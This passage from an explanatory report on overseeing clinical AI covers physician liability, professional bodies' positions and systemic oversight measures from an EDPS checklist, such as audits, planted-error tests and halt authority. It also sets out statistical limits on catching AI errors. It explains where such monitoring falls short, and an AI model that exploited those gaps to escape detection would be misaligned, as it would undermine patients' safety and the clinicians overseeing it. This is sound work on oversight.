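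The AMA also says patients will rely on physicians for accountability that technology cannot provide, yet it wants laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI they used as intended causes harm. These positions are compatible if the protection covers only errors that a physician could not reasonably have recognized, because broader protection would make the physician's accountability merely nominal.

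The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. It set out this position in a policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024). Like Parsons and Rodman's argument, the College's position is easier to defend for treatment choices than for diagnosis. Both organizations represent physicians, so they have an interest in keeping decisions in physicians' hands.

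### Overseeing the system instead of each answer

People who cannot tell which answers are wrong may still notice that a system is failing. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a hospital eventually learns the true diagnosis for 400 of each month's patients. The hospital should find about 20 errors a month. If the error rate doubled, it would find about 40, far more than chance is likely to produce. A doctor who saw 20 of these patients would see about two errors instead of one, and would probably not notice the change.

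Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight from real-time oversight of individual answers. In their example, software looks for bleeding on head scans, and radiologists check its findings as they work. A senior radiologist also audits past decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the software's performance.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, lists practical measures of this kind:

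- auditing a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10%
- recording and analysing every override
- planting errors to test reviewers, where this would not affect real people
- testing reviewers' decisions without the system
- letting reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal
- looking for the causes of failures instead of scapegoats
- reassessing the oversight whenever the system changes.

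The checklist also warns against using oversight to compensate for a bad system. An institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly.

Audits and incident reports have limits when the AI is better than its reviewers. Like experts who write an answer key, auditors who judge past decisions by their own opinions may mark the AI wrong when it is right, so they should rely on facts that emerged later where they can. Incident reports include only the failures that somebody noticed, so a fall in reports could mean that there were fewer errors or that people were paying less attention.

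A test with planted errors needs many of them to be useful. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The test also has to include correct answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Systemic oversight matters most when nobody reviews the individual answers. ChestLink, the software described earlier, already makes a limited clinical decision when it reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist. If half of a hospital's X-rays are normal, the published rates imply that about one in 365 of the X-rays ChestLink clears is abnormal. A radiologist who re-read 1,000 cleared X-rays would have about three errors to find, and might miss some because they are so rare. The hospital could find other errors by checking whether patients with cleared X-rays were later diagnosed with a disease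 that was visible on the original image.
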